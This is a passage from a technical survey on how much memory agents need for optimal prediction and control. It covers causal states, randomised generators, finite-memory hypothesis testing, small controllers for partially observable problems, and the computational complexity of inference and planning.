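In practice, this exception helps only an agent that can consult its full history. Suppose an agent stores only "next is 0" and then sees the 0. It can't tell whether the next symbol is another 0 or a 1. Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, state the general rule that if a memory gives the right probabilities for the next observation, and the agent can update it using only its old state and the new observation, it is sufficient for predicting the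 whole future. The agent could find the probability of any longer sequence by going through it one symbol at a time, updating its memory and multiplying the probabilities. So an agent with no record outside its memory must distinguish the causal states even if it predicts only one step ahead.

The theorem also assumes an infinite past, which can make the memory smaller. Suppose the agent in the Tiger problem only listens. After infinitely many growls it would know where the tiger is, so there are two causal states and the statistical complexity is 1 bit. After 100 growls it can't be certain, and its exact forecast depends on d, the number of left growls minus the number of right growls. Remembering d takes about 4.9 bits on average, and this grows with the number of growls. Löhr gives a similar example with two biased coins.

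Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume that the probabilities are known exactly and don't change over time, that observations and time steps are discrete, and that the agent has no source of information besides the process itself.

### Coarser than the posterior

Löhr shows that the posterior over hidden states is always sufficient for predicting observations, so causal states are never finer than the posterior, but they can be coarser. Suppose a random switch turns the lamp in the next room on or off at every step, with equal probability, and makes a high click for on and a low click for off. After a high click, the posterior assigns probability 1 to the lamp being on, and after a low click, it assigns probability 1 to the lamp being off. Future clicks have the same distribution in either case, so every history belongs to the same causal state. An agent can therefore predict the clicks as well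 as possible with no memory, while remembering the posterior takes 1 bit.

The posterior also depends on which hidden states the model includes. Modeling the clicks as flips of a fair coin, with a single hidden state, would give a posterior that never changed. The causal states would be the same under both models because they depend only on the probabilities of observations. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) treats posteriors and causal states as equivalent, but it takes the hidden states from the smallest model that generates the process. That model would not contain two lamp states with identical futures, since merging them would make it smaller.

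### A bit of memory for a weak pattern

A sequence of 0s and 1s in which each symbol repeats the one before it with probability 0.55 has two causal states, one for each possible last symbol. They are equally likely, so the statistical complexity is 1 bit.

The statistical complexity is one bit, even though the last symbol only reduces the uncertainty about the next one from 1 bit to about 0.993 bits. The past and the future therefore share only about 0.007 bits of information. In *Taxonomy of Prediction*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) call the difference between the statistical complexity and this shared information the "crypticity" of the process, which is about 0.993 bits here. They explain that a perfect predictor must store whatever it needs to exploit the correlations in a nearly random process, even if those correlations improve its forecasts only marginally. If the probability of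 a repeat were exactly 0.5, the two causal states would merge and the statistical complexity would fall to zero.

Jurgens and Crutchfield also distinguish prediction from retrodiction, working out the probabilities of possible pasts from the future. The two tasks generally need different states, and one may need infinitely many when the other needs only a few.

### Generating the future with less

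Löhr and Ay (2009), in *Non-sufficient Memories That Are Sufficient for Prediction*, proposed a weaker kind of prediction. The agent uses its history to choose a memory state, possibly at random, and then forgets the history. A generator then produces an imagined future from that state. The memory is good enough if, for every history, the imagined futures have the same probabilities as the real ones.

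Their example, which Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, analyse in detail, works for the sequence above. After each symbol, the generator stores that symbol with probability 0.1. Otherwise it stores the instruction "toss a fair coin". If it has stored a symbol, it outputs that symbol again, and if it has stored the instruction, it outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The probability of a repeat is therefore

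0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

The generator then chooses a new memory state in the same way, using only the symbol it has just produced. The probability of a repeat stays 0.55 at every later step, so longer sequences also have the right probabilities.

This memory has three states. It contains "0" with probability 0.05, "1" with probability 0.05 and the coin instruction with probability 0.9, so its entropy is about 0.57 bits, compared with 1 bit for the causal states.

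The generator reduces the average information stored, but it needs more states. The memories of a thousand independent generators could be compressed together to about 570 bits, yet each generator needs three distinct memory states, while an agent that remembers the last symbol needs two. A limit on the number of states would therefore favour the causal states.

### Why the generator's memory does badly at betting

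Suppose an agent bets one unit on each symbol at even odds. If it remembers the last symbol, it bets on a repeat and gains 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 per bet on average. An agent with the generator's memory knows the last symbol only a tenth of the time and otherwise has to guess, so it gains 0.01 per bet on average. If placing a bet costs 0.05 and the agents have to bet every time, the first agent makes 0.05 per bet and the second loses 0.04.

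The second agent would do even worse if it mistook its memory state for a forecast. After storing a 0, the generator always outputs another 0, so an agent that relied on this might pay 0.90 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next symbol is 0, when the ticket is worth only 0.55. After storing the coin instruction, the agent would sell tickets on either symbol at 0.51. An opponent who remembered the last symbol would buy only tickets on a repeat and gain 0.04 on each, on average.

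The correct forecast, 0.55, is an average over the memory states the agent might have stored, and no single state contains it. Löhr makes the same point about sampling. An agent that keeps its history can imagine futures with the right probabilities by choosing a new memory state for each one. If it forgets the history and starts every future from the same state, the probabilities may be wrong.

A sufficient statistic avoids this problem for every kind of bet. *Prediction Processes* cites Blackwell and Girshick's theorem that an agent can follow an optimal strategy using only a sufficient statistic, under any rule for scoring decisions. By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, for reasonable scoring rules, an agent can also improve on a strategy based on an insufficient statistic by using a sufficient one.

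### Where the saving comes from

The generator saves memory only because its memory state depends partly on chance. Löhr proves that if the history alone determines the state, a memory sufficient for generating is also sufficient for predicting. Two histories that lead to the same state produce generated futures with the same probabilities. If those probabilities are correct for both histories, the real futures must also have the same probabilities, so the histories belong to the same causal state.

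Once memory can be random, the three-state generator isn't the smallest. Ruebeck and colleagues worked out the smallest generator, measured by entropy, for every sequence of 0s and 1s in which each symbol depends only on the one before. For a repeat probability of 0.55, their formulas give a generator with two states. One state always outputs 1. The other outputs 0 with probability 0.55 and 1 with probability 0.45. After a 0, the generator always goes to the second state, so it produces another 0 with probability 0.55. After a 1, it goes to the first state with probability 2/11 and to the second with probability 9/11, so the probability of another 1 is

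2/11 × 1 + 9/11 × 0.45 = 0.55

The first state occurs only one time in eleven, and the memory has an entropy of about 0.44 bits.

This solution isn't unique. A mirror-image generator, with a state that always outputs 0, has the same entropy but treats the histories differently. So the uniqueness that Shalizi and Crutchfield proved for prediction does not hold for generation. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) notes that a canonical choice among generators smaller than the causal states had "evaded solution". It adds that predicting with such a generator requires a probability distribution over its states rather than a single state.

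Ruebeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a mouse fleeing a fox. The mouse has to generate a path that is hard to predict, and the fox has to predict it. The mouse can run a small generator and store only the generator's current state. If the fox predicts by modelling the mouse's generator, it needs the posterior over the generator's states, or at least enough of it to make the same forecasts.

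### When there are infinitely many causal states

Predicting a process can require infinite memory even when generating it requires only a finite amount. One of Löhr's examples has two hidden states, 0 and 1. At each step, with probability 0.8, the process outputs the name of its current state and stays there. Otherwise it outputs the other symbol, and its next state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. (Löhr lets these numbers vary.) A generator needs only two memory states, or 1 bit.

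A predictor needs y, the posterior probability that the process is now in state 1. If y is 0.5 at the start, it has these values after two symbols:

| Last two symbols | Posterior y | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.014 | 0.208 |
| 1, 0 | 0.346 | 0.408 |
| 0, 1 | 0.654 | 0.592 |
| 1, 1 | 0.986 | 0.792 |

Each further symbol doubles the number of possible posteriors, and each posterior gives a different forecast. With an infinite past, there are uncountably many causal states and the statistical complexity is infinite, although the past and the future share at most 1 bit of information. Jurgens and Crutchfield say that processes with hidden states typically have finite shared information and infinite statistical complexity.

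An observer can't avoid the problem by keeping a two-state memory like the generator's and updating it as symbols arrive. Löhr warns that memories good enough for generating may not allow such updates, and this process is an example. Suppose the memory is in state 1 with the correct probability, y. Whatever rule the observer uses to update the memory after the next symbol, the new probability is a linear function of y. The Bayes update is not linear, because it divides by the probability of the symbol, which depends on y, so the memory soon has the wrong probabilities. In the 0.55 example the agent can update its memory correctly, but only because the latest symbol contains all the information it needs.

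Perfect prediction can also require a lot of memory for almost no benefit. In another of Löhr's examples, the process has a free state and a locked state. In the free state it outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 1 it moves to the locked state. In the locked state it always outputs 1, and each time it has a small chance of returning to the free state. If that chance is 0.001, the generator's memory has an entropy of about 0.02 bits. A perfect predictor has to remember exactly how many 1s it has seen since the last 0, which takes about 12.4 bits on average.

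Nearly all of that memory records tiny differences in probability. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is zero after one 1, 0.0005 after two and 0.00049975 after three, and it hardly changes after that. An agent that distinguished only between no 1s, one 1, and two or more would predict almost perfectly with a memory of about 0.02 bits.

### Nearly perfect prediction

Marzen and Crutchfield ask how much memory nearly perfect prediction requires when there are infinitely many causal states. They define the loss, d, as the amount of information about the future that the past contains but the memory lacks. They then compare two ways of building a finite memory.

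One option is to store the last L symbols. The number of possible sequences grows roughly like e^(h₀L), and the loss shrinks roughly like e^(−λL), where h₀ and λ are constants of the process, so the agent needs about (1/d)^(h₀/λ) memory states to achieve a loss of d. This number can be very large, because λ can be arbitrarily small even for a process with few hidden states.

The other is to round the posterior. The agent divides the space of possible posteriors into small cells of width w and remembers only which cell its posterior is in. Similar posteriors give similar forecasts, so the loss shrinks at least in proportion to w. The number of cells that contain any posteriors grows like (1/w)^D, where D is the box-counting dimension, a measure of how thoroughly the posteriors fill the space.

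The agent can use whichever method needs less memory, so the number of states it needs grows no faster than

(1/d)^min(h₀/λ, D)

as d becomes small. In Löhr's example with two hidden states, the posterior is a single number, so D is at most 1. Reducing the loss to a tenth then takes at most about ten times as many memory states. In one of Marzen and Crutchfield's examples, with three hidden states, D is about 1.9 and the bound is about 80 times as many.

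They give a similar bound on the entropy of the memory, and this bound grows only in proportion to log(1/d). Even when perfect prediction needs infinitely many bits, each tenfold reduction in the loss adds at most a roughly constant number of bits.

Limited data also restrict how much memory is worth having. With T observations, a learner can measure the loss only to within about 1/√T, so it cannot justify adding memory states that reduce the loss by less than that. If D is 1, the number of states it can justify grows no faster than √T.

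Marzen and Crutchfield conclude that rounding the posterior can beat storing recent symbols in many situations. They say that exceptions exist, but that finding one rigorously is an open problem. Their results are upper bounds on the memory needed, so they show that a rounded posterior is a good design, but not that the best finite memory must be one.

In Löhr's example, storing recent symbols is itself a way of rounding the posterior. The last two symbols show whether y is below 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.5, between 0.5 and 0.9, or above 0.9. Rounding to four equal cells would instead put the boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

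But an agent that remembers only its cell may not be able to work out its next cell. If y is between 0 and 0.25 and the next symbol is 1, the new posterior is between 0.5 and about 0.79, which could be in either of the top two cells. Marzen and Crutchfield's bounds don't account for this difficulty, because they apply to an agent that can compute its cell from the whole past. An agent that stores the last two symbols can always update its memory exactly by dropping the older symbol and adding the new one.

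## Memory too small for optimal behaviour

An agent that rounds its posterior needs only a finite memory but loses a little accuracy. When the memory is too small for optimal control, it cannot hold a sufficient statistic, and every policy loses some reward. In some problems, the best policy keeps a coarser version of the posterior. In others, such as guessing a hidden bit from noisy readings, a finite memory that is a function of the posterior does no better than chance.

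### The cost of missing bits

Kutay and colleagues define D(B) as the best expected reward that any policy can achieve minus the best that a controller with B bits of memory can achieve. If D(B) is zero, 2^B memory states are enough for optimal control. Their controllers may randomise and may change their rules over time. The memory limit applies only to what the agent carries over from earlier steps, because it sees its latest observation directly when it acts.

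One can prove that a small memory must lose reward by finding a "decision witness", a set of N labelled regions in the space of posteriors. In each region, one action is best and every other action loses at least η in expected future reward. Regions with different labels have different best actions after the same observation. Posteriors for which the best actions are nearly tied get no label. In the Tiger problem, for example, the labels could be "open right", "open left" and "listen".

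If the agent's posterior is in a labelled region at step t, the agent has to work out the label from its memory and its latest observation, or risk losing η. The total loss is therefore at least

γ^t × η × Pr(E) × (H − I − 1) / log₂ N

Apart from discounting, three factors determine the size of the loss: the penalty η for a wrong action, the probability Pr(E) that the agent is in a labelled region, and the remaining uncertainty about the label. The third factor depends on H, the uncertainty in bits after the latest observation, and I, the most bits of it that any memory of the allowed size can remove. If this factor is negative, it counts as zero.

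The −1 comes from Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for a given amount of uncertainty. The −1 makes the bound weak when there are few labels. With only two labels, H is at most 1 bit, so the bound is always zero.

Kutay and colleagues get a much sharper result in a tracking game. An object moves around a ring of K positions by a small random step each time, and the agent earns 1 whenever it names the current position. The first observation shows the position. After that, the agent sees the position with probability q, and otherwise sees only how far the object has just moved. An agent with enough memory always knows the position and earns 1/(1 − γ) in total. With B bits, if 2^B divides K, the smallest possible loss is exactly

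D(B) = γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) × (1 − 2^B/K)

With K = 16, γ = 0.9 and q = 0.25, the agent can earn 10 with enough memory. It loses about 6.33 of this with no memory, 5.91 with 1 bit, 5.06 with 2 bits, 3.375 with 3 bits and nothing with 4. Each bit reduces the loss by twice as much as the one before, so the fourth reduces it by more than the first three together.

For 3 bits of memory, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of zero on the loss, since 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. The exact result comes from counting. Eight memory states can pick out at most eight of the sixteen equally likely positions, so the agent is wrong at least half the time when it sees only a movement.

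One memory that achieves this is the remainder when the position is divided by 8. It merges positions on opposite sides of the ring, such as 3 and 11. If the object then moves two steps forward, the agent knows the object is at 5 or 13, and it can always guess the lower number. The agent couldn't keep its memory up to date if it merged neighbouring positions instead. If it knew only that the object was at 0 or 1, a step forward would put the object at 1 or 2, which belong to different pairs.

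An agent with full memory is always certain of one position, so the remainder is a function of the posterior. But the remainder gives even odds on two opposite positions, and an agent with full memory never holds those odds.

### Controllers built from stored probabilities

Kutay and colleagues also propose RECAP, a method for building small controllers. Each memory state stands for a stored probability distribution over the hidden states. When an observation arrives, the agent updates the stored distribution by Bayes' rule, chooses an action, works out the distribution for the next step and replaces it with the nearest stored one. A search chooses which distributions to store by comparing candidates from simulated runs. It penalises rounding errors, errors that build up over repeated updates, and lost reward, with half the weight on lost reward.

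They tested RECAP on eleven standard problems with 2 to 4 bits of memory. The table gives average rewards on five of them. The fourth column is for a controller that works the same way, except that its stored distributions only have to be close to those in the simulated runs. The last column is for a planner that keeps the full posterior.

| Problem | Bits | RECAP | Closeness only | Full posterior |
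|---|---|---|---|---|
| shuttle | 3 | 32.94 | 24.83 | 32.94 |
| mini_hall2 | 4 | 2.72 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| 4x4 | 4 | 3.71 | 0.54 | 3.73 |
| network | 3 | 272.62 | 275.60 | 290.10 |
| 4x5x2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 2.08 |

RECAP matched the full-posterior planner to two decimal places on five of the eleven problems. It had only 2 bits on two of those five, and 2 bits earned 0.47 on a third. The large gaps between the third and fourth columns show that a small memory should keep the differences between posteriors that matter for action, even if it represents the posteriors less accurately.

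Another 4-bit controller might do better on 4x5x2, so the poor result there doesn't show that 4 bits are too few for that problem. Kutay and colleagues prove an upper limit on RECAP's loss, but only when the discount factor times a certain constant is less than 1. That constant is at least 98 in their experiments, so the limit doesn't apply to them, and the evidence for the design comes from the benchmarks.

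The results also don't show that the best small controllers must work with probabilities. RECAP's memory states represent distributions because its designers built it that way, and the same is true of every rival in the experiments except one that stores recent observations. Kutay and colleagues note that when an algorithm searches directly for a good controller, the memory states hold whatever proved useful in the search and need not be related to the posterior.

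### An error that more data cannot remove

A much older problem shows how an agent can make the best use of a small memory. The agent reads the hidden bit from the three-reading example, and each reading is correct with probability 0.8. The bit never changes, but the readings now go on forever, and the agent guesses the bit after each one. With unlimited memory, it could count the 1s and 0s, and its chance of error would fall towards zero.

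Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well an agent can do with m memory states and one fixed update rule, which may use chance. When the two hypotheses are equally likely, its long-run probability of error cannot be lower than

1 / (1 + r^((m−1)/2))

where r compares the strongest evidence for one hypothesis with the strongest evidence for the other. Here a reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by 4, and a reading of 0 divides them by 4, so r = 4/(1/4) = 16.

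The table compares this limit with the error of a plain counter. The counter moves up one state after a 1 and down one after a 0, stays in place when it can go no further, and answers 1 when it is in the upper half of its states. Hellman (1972) analysed counters of this kind in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*.

| Memory states | Lowest possible error | Error of a plain counter |
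|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.39% | 3.8% |
| 6 | 0.10% | 1.5% |

The counter loses accuracy in its middle states. If the bit is 1, a five-state counter spends four times as long in each state as in the one below, so the times from bottom to top are in the proportion 1:4:16:64:256. The ratio of 256 to 1 between the top and bottom states is good, but the agent also passes through the middle states, where it is wrong much more often.

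The agent makes fewer errors if it leaves the end states less often. Suppose that it ignores 99 out of 100 readings of 0 in the top state, chosen at random, and does the same with readings of 1 in the bottom state. It then spends 100 times as long at each end. The ratio of time spent at the two ends is still 256 to 1, but the agent is in a middle state only about 0.3% of the time, and its error falls to 0.43%. Making it leave even less often brings the error closer to the limit of 1/257, or 0.39%.

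The agent must still leave the ends sometimes. If it started in the middle and never left an end after reaching it, it would be wrong 5.9% of the time, because a few misleading readings at the start could keep it at the wrong end forever. Hellman and Cover found that, in general, no machine is exactly optimal, because there is always a slightly better one that leaves the ends more rarely. A machine that never leaves them is much worse.

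This reluctance is also a disadvantage in the short run. If the bit is 1 and the agent is in the bottom state, it stays there for 125 readings on average. Such delays barely affect the error rates above, because those are averages over an endless series.

### Chance in place of memory

An agent can ignore 99 readings out of 100 at random instead of counting to every hundredth one, which saves the memory states a counter would need. The saving can be much larger with other kinds of evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased so that it lands tails only once in a million tosses. An agent with two memory states, "fair" and "biased", can switch to "fair" after any tail and switch back to "biased" with probability 1/1,000 after each head. If the coin is fair, frequent tails keep the agent in "fair" most of the time. If it is biased, the agent returns to "biased" about a thousand tosses after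 a rare tail. In either case, it is wrong about 0.1% of the time.

A deterministic agent with two states that remembers only the last toss is wrong half the time when the coin is fair. A deterministic agent could get its average error down to 0.1% by counting heads since the last tail and saying "biased" after nine in a row, but this takes ten states. Hellman and Cover (1971) proved in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that there is no upper limit on how much memory randomising can save. For any number of states m, there are problems in which every deterministic agent with m states does little better than guessing, while a randomised one with two states is almost always right.

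The advantage of randomisation looks smaller when memory is measured in bits. Hellman showed that for any given problem, a deterministic machine with some fixed number of extra bits does better than the best randomised one, however large the memories are. In the hidden-bit problem, a plain counter needs less than one extra bit to match the lower limit on error. For instance, a six-state counter has an error equal to the limit for four states.

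Randomness also helps in the Tiger problem when the agent has one state too few. The best five-state controller earns an average of 1.08 per step, while listening forever earns −1. With four states, the agent can use two to open the doors and two to remember which side the last growl came from. It can then open a door as soon as a new growl matches the remembered side. But after a reset, the remembered side comes from a meaningless sound, so the agent sometimes opens a door after a single real growl. This controller averages −0.95 per step. If the agent opens a door only 40% of the time when a growl matches, and otherwise keeps listening, the average rises to about −0.08. The extra listening lets real growls replace the meaningless sound in memory, so the agent chooses the right door 94% of the time instead of 90%.

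A decision rule that changes over time can remove the limit on error. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz note in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* that Cover described such a machine with only four states, whose error approaches zero. But the machine also needs unlimited memory to keep track of the time. Kutay and colleagues give their controllers a clock that doesn't count towards the memory limit, so their lower bounds hold even for agents with this advantage.

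### Why the best memory cannot follow the posterior

In the hidden-bit problem, the posterior depends only on d, the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. Suppose the agent's memory is a function of the posterior, and so of d, and is updated by a fixed rule. Because the memory has finitely many states, two values of d must share one, say 3 and 8. If the next reading is a 1, they become 4 and 9, which must also share a state because the same rule was applied to the same memory and reading. If the next reading is a 0, the same reasoning shows that 2 and 7 must share a state. Repeating the argument shows that every pair of values five apart must share a state.

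Such a memory can record only the remainder when d is divided by five. In the long run, every remainder is equally common whether the bit is 0 or 1, so the agent can only guess. The same argument works for any other pair of values. The remainder is useless here, even though it is the best thing to remember in the tracking game.

To do better than chance, a deterministic agent with finite memory must therefore treat some histories differently even though they give the same posterior. The plain five-state counter does this because it doesn't record how far past an end state it would have gone. Starting in the middle state, it ends in the second-lowest state after four 1s followed by three 0s, but in the top state after three 0s followed by four 1s. The posterior probability that the bit is 1 is 0.8 in both cases, but the counter outputs 0 after the first sequence and 1 after the second.

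This makes claim 1 false, because behaviour no longer depends on the history only through the posterior. In the cue-and-answer game, claim 1 failed only where two actions were tied. Here there is no tie, and naming 0 is a mistake that an agent with more memory would avoid. The posterior determines even less of what the randomised machines do, since two copies of the same machine can receive the same readings and give different answers.

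### Three ways to attach a probability to a memory state

One could describe the same five-state counter as a rounded posterior. An agent behaves exactly like the counter if it stores one of the probabilities 1/17, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 16/17, updates it by Bayes' rule after each reading, and rounds the result to the nearest of the five. Adjacent values are one reading apart, so a 1 moves the agent up one place and a 0 moves it down one, except at the ends. At 16/17, for example, another 1 gives 64/65, which rounds back to 16/17.

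An outsider who knew how the counter worked, but saw only its current state, would assign different probabilities from the rounding agent. In the long run, the top state is 256 times as common when the bit is 1 as when it is 0, so the outsider would give 1 a probability of 256/257, or about 0.996, in that state. This is how often the counter's answer is correct there. The rounding agent's probability of 16/17, or about 0.941, is too low because its rounded number leaves out all the readings of 1 that it received after reaching the top.

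A third agent could run the counter without probabilities, using only five labels and a rule for moving between them. All three descriptions fit the same behaviour, but only the rounding agent uses a probability to choose its next state. The outsider can calculate a probability for any memory, including the useless remainder of d, for which the probability is always one half.

The rounding agent does worse if it stores the outsider's more accurate numbers, which are 1/257, 1/17, 0.5, 16/17 and 256/257. It starts at 0.5, and a reading of 1 raises this to 0.8, which rounds to 16/17. If the next reading is a 0, Bayes' rule lowers 16/17 to 0.8, which rounds to 16/17 again. The agent can never change its guess after the first reading, so its guess is wrong 20% of the time, though a five-state memory can bring the error close to 0.39%.

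Jakobsen (2025), in *Coarse Bayesian Updating*, gives a general model of agents that hold one of a limited set of beliefs. The agent divides all possible posteriors into convex cells and picks one representative from each. After a signal, it finds the cell that contains the correct posterior and adopts that cell's representative. Jakobsen proves that an agent updates in this way exactly when three conditions hold:

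1. Its new belief depends only on how likely the signal was in each state relative to the others.
2. If either of two signals would lead it to the same belief, it also adopts that belief on learning only that one of the two occurred.
3. If the correct posterior is one of the beliefs it can hold, it adopts that belief.

The model limits which beliefs an agent can hold, but not necessarily its memory. Under what Jakobsen calls a pooled rule, the agent applies the partition to everything it has seen so far. For the hidden bit, it would need to remember d exactly to find the right cell. Under a sequential rule, the agent updates from its current representative after each signal, as the rounding agent does, so the order of the signals can matter. Jakobsen also assumes that the agent has a belief after each signal, so the model describes how an agent with beliefs might simplify them and doesn't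 address whether a limited agent needs beliefs.

### Biases that are optimal

Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, asks how an agent with a small memory should weigh evidence before making one decision at an unknown time. After each reading there is a small, constant chance that the readings stop and the agent must name the bit. When that chance is small enough, the best rule is like Hellman and Cover's: the agent moves one state at a time and, once it reaches either end of its range of states, ignores nearly all evidence against its view.

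Wilson shows that this rule produces several biases that psychologists have observed in people. In the short run, early readings count for too much, because a few of them can move the agent to an end state, where it then stays. Over very long series, the latest readings count for too much instead. Agents can also become more divided after seeing the same evidence. For example, two agents with four memory states might start in the second and third states, and both see a 0 and then two 1s. The first agent drops to the bottom state and will probably stay there. The other drops to the second state and then climbs to the top. An agent using Bayes' rule would move towards 1 from either starting point.

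When signals differ in strength, the best rule ignores all but the strongest signal in each direction. Hu (2022), in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers*, similarly finds that if the chance of having to decide is fixed and one signal is close enough to conclusive, the agent should adopt that signal's conclusion and ignore everything that comes later. An agent with unlimited memory, by contrast, would change its mind given enough contrary evidence.

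These results show that a biased agent may be making the best use of a small memory, but not that people have these biases for that reason, since other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

Wilson defines the belief at each memory state as the probability that the bit is 1, given that the agent is in that state when it has to decide. With five states and readings that are 80% accurate, the beliefs approach 1/257, 1/17, 0.5, 16/17 and 256/257 as the chance of stopping becomes small. Someone who remembered exactly four readings would have the same five posteriors, depending on how many of the four were 1s. The agent behaves as though it could store four readings and, on getting a new one, either replaced an old reading that pointed the other way or ignored the new one.

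These beliefs are worth taking seriously because Wilson proves that an agent that held them would never want to depart from the optimal rule at a single step if it expected to follow the rule afterwards. The 2014 version of *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* presents the rule as an equilibrium of a game in which each memory state has its own player. The proof depends on the constant chance of stopping, which keeps the agent from learning anything about how much time is left. With a known deadline, an agent could sometimes infer the time and might then want to break the rule.

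Jakobsen accordingly treats Wilson's agent as updating by cells and representatives, but the agent also has to randomise at the boundary between cells. When the chance of stopping is very small, a 1 in the fourth state and a 0 in the top state both lead to odds of about 64 to 1. The agent always moves up in the first case, but in the second it usually stays and occasionally moves down. If it always put those odds in the upper cell, it would never leave the top state, and if it always put them in the lower cell, it would never reach it.

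However, Wilson's beliefs are the outsider's kind of probability. An outsider calculates them from how often the agent is in each state when the bit is 0 and when it is 1, and must know the rule to do so. The agent can follow the rule without them. As with the Tiger controller, the same rule also suits sensors of different accuracy. If the readings are 70% accurate instead of 80%, the belief attached to the top state falls from about 0.996 to 0.967, but nothing in the agent has to change.

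Wilson's results, like Hellman and Cover's, also depend on the hidden bit staying the same. In *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory*, Monte and Said (2010) let the bit flip between readings. If readings are correct with probability 0.8 and the bit flips with probability 0.16 or more, an agent that remembers only the last reading does as well in the long run as one that computes the full posterior. Old evidence goes out of date so quickly that the posterior never stays above 0.8 or below 0.2 for long, and one new reading is always enough to reverse the best guess.

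## What limits on computation change

A memory limit restricts how much information an agent carries from one step to the next, but not how much it computes at each step. An agent with four memory states could still spend a year computing each decision. Limits on computation can restrict the time each decision takes, the total size of the agent's program and stored data, or the computation used to find the policy.

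### Time and size together

A time limit alone does not exclude the lookup table. If the table is a tree, the agent follows one branch after each observation, so a history of T observations takes about T steps. After 100 growls in the Tiger problem, the agent has taken 100 steps through a tree that ends in 2^100 branches, and it has spent no more time on each growl than an agent that counts them.

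The brute-force program is short, so a limit on program size alone does not exclude it. The program adds up the weight of every path the hidden state could have taken. If the hidden state can switch between two values at each step, there are 2^100 paths after 100 steps.

A joint limit on time and size excludes both. One such limit caps the number of gates in a circuit, which is a fixed network of simple logical operations. Each gate operates once per decision, and the circuit has nowhere else to store data, so the cap limits both work and storage. A circuit that holds the whole table needs at least one gate per row. The Tiger counter easily meets such a limit because it does one addition per growl. The wall-following policy also meets it easily, though it retains almost nothing of the posterior.

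The computation needed to find a policy is separate from the computation needed to run it. A search might take centuries and still produce a policy that is small and fast to run. An agent that inherits the policy does not have to repeat the search.

### The cost of keeping a posterior

A joint limit on memory and computation can also prevent an agent from computing the posterior. Updating an explicit list of n probabilities takes about n² multiplications, because the agent considers every pair of an old state and a new one. This is trivial for the Tiger problem. But if the hidden state consists of 30 yes-or-no variables, it has 2^30 possible values, and one update takes about 2^60 multiplications. At a billion multiplications a second, that is more than 36 years.

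The structure of the problem can greatly reduce the computation needed. Suppose the 30 variables are lamps that switch on and off independently, and each makes its own clicks. The agent can keep one probability per lamp and update all 30 with about 120 multiplications. But if a buzzer also sounds whenever an odd number of lamps are on, the lamps' states are no longer independent after the agent hears it, and 30 separate probabilities cannot describe the posterior exactly.

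Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard in general. A belief network describes many variables compactly by listing, for each one, the few others it directly depends on. For example, a network might contain 30 fair coins, plus variables that combine the coins through "and", "or" and "not", with the last variable true exactly when the coins satisfy some logical formula. The probability that this variable is true is above zero exactly when at least one of the 2^30 outcomes satisfies the formula. A fast method for computing such probabilities in every network could therefore be used to decide quickly whether any given formula has a solution, and so to solve every problem in the class NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

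Cooper's theorem is a worst-case result. As *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains, it covers methods that must work for any type of network and any choice of observed variables. Known algorithms take less than exponential time for some classes of network. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent in a particular environment has an intractable posterior. It also doesn't show that acting well is intractable, since an agent may be able to choose a good action without computing the posterior.

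### From the posterior to the action

An agent that can compute and store the posterior may still be unable to use it to find an optimal policy. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares how hard it is to find optimal policies in several kinds of decision problem. If the agent sees the state, an algorithm can find an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent gets no observations, the problem is NP-complete. If it sees the state only partly and the number of steps is finite, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

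They also show that, even with unlimited precomputation, an agent most likely has no general way to carry out an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory while it acts. This result depends on widely held but unproven conjectures about complexity classes. The lookup table is consistent with it because the table needs exponential memory.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's problems list the hidden states explicitly, so with n states an update takes only n² multiplications, and an agent can keep the exact posterior. If the agent could also compute the best action from the posterior efficiently, it would have the efficient method that they consider unlikely. The difficulty must therefore lie in choosing the action. The sufficiency theorem guarantees that some function from posteriors to actions is optimal, but not that a limited agent can compute it. This hardness result is also a worst-case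 one, and in the Tiger problem the function is a simple threshold.

Restricting the search to policies with a short description makes it easier in theory, but it remains hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that, over a finite number of steps, calculating the expected reward of such a policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of a very large number of cases have some property. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, which roughly means searching for a solution when checking each candidate requires solving a PP problem.

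### Predicting from a short window

If exact filtering is too expensive, an agent can remember only the last few observations and look up a forecast in a table. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that this works surprisingly well on average. They compare the agent with an optimal predictor that knows the process and remembers its whole past. The agent's error is the extra surprise, in bits per observation, that comes from using its forecasts instead of the optimal ones. For the best table over the last ℓ observations,

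average error ≤ I / ℓ

where I is the information that the past and the future share.

The argument divides time into blocks of ℓ observations. Within a block, the window reaches back at least to the block's start, so the agent can lack only information from before the block. Whenever that missing information would have improved a forecast, the next observation reveals some of it, and the agent keeps it for the rest of the block. The losses in a block therefore add up to at most I, or an average of at most I/ℓ per observation.

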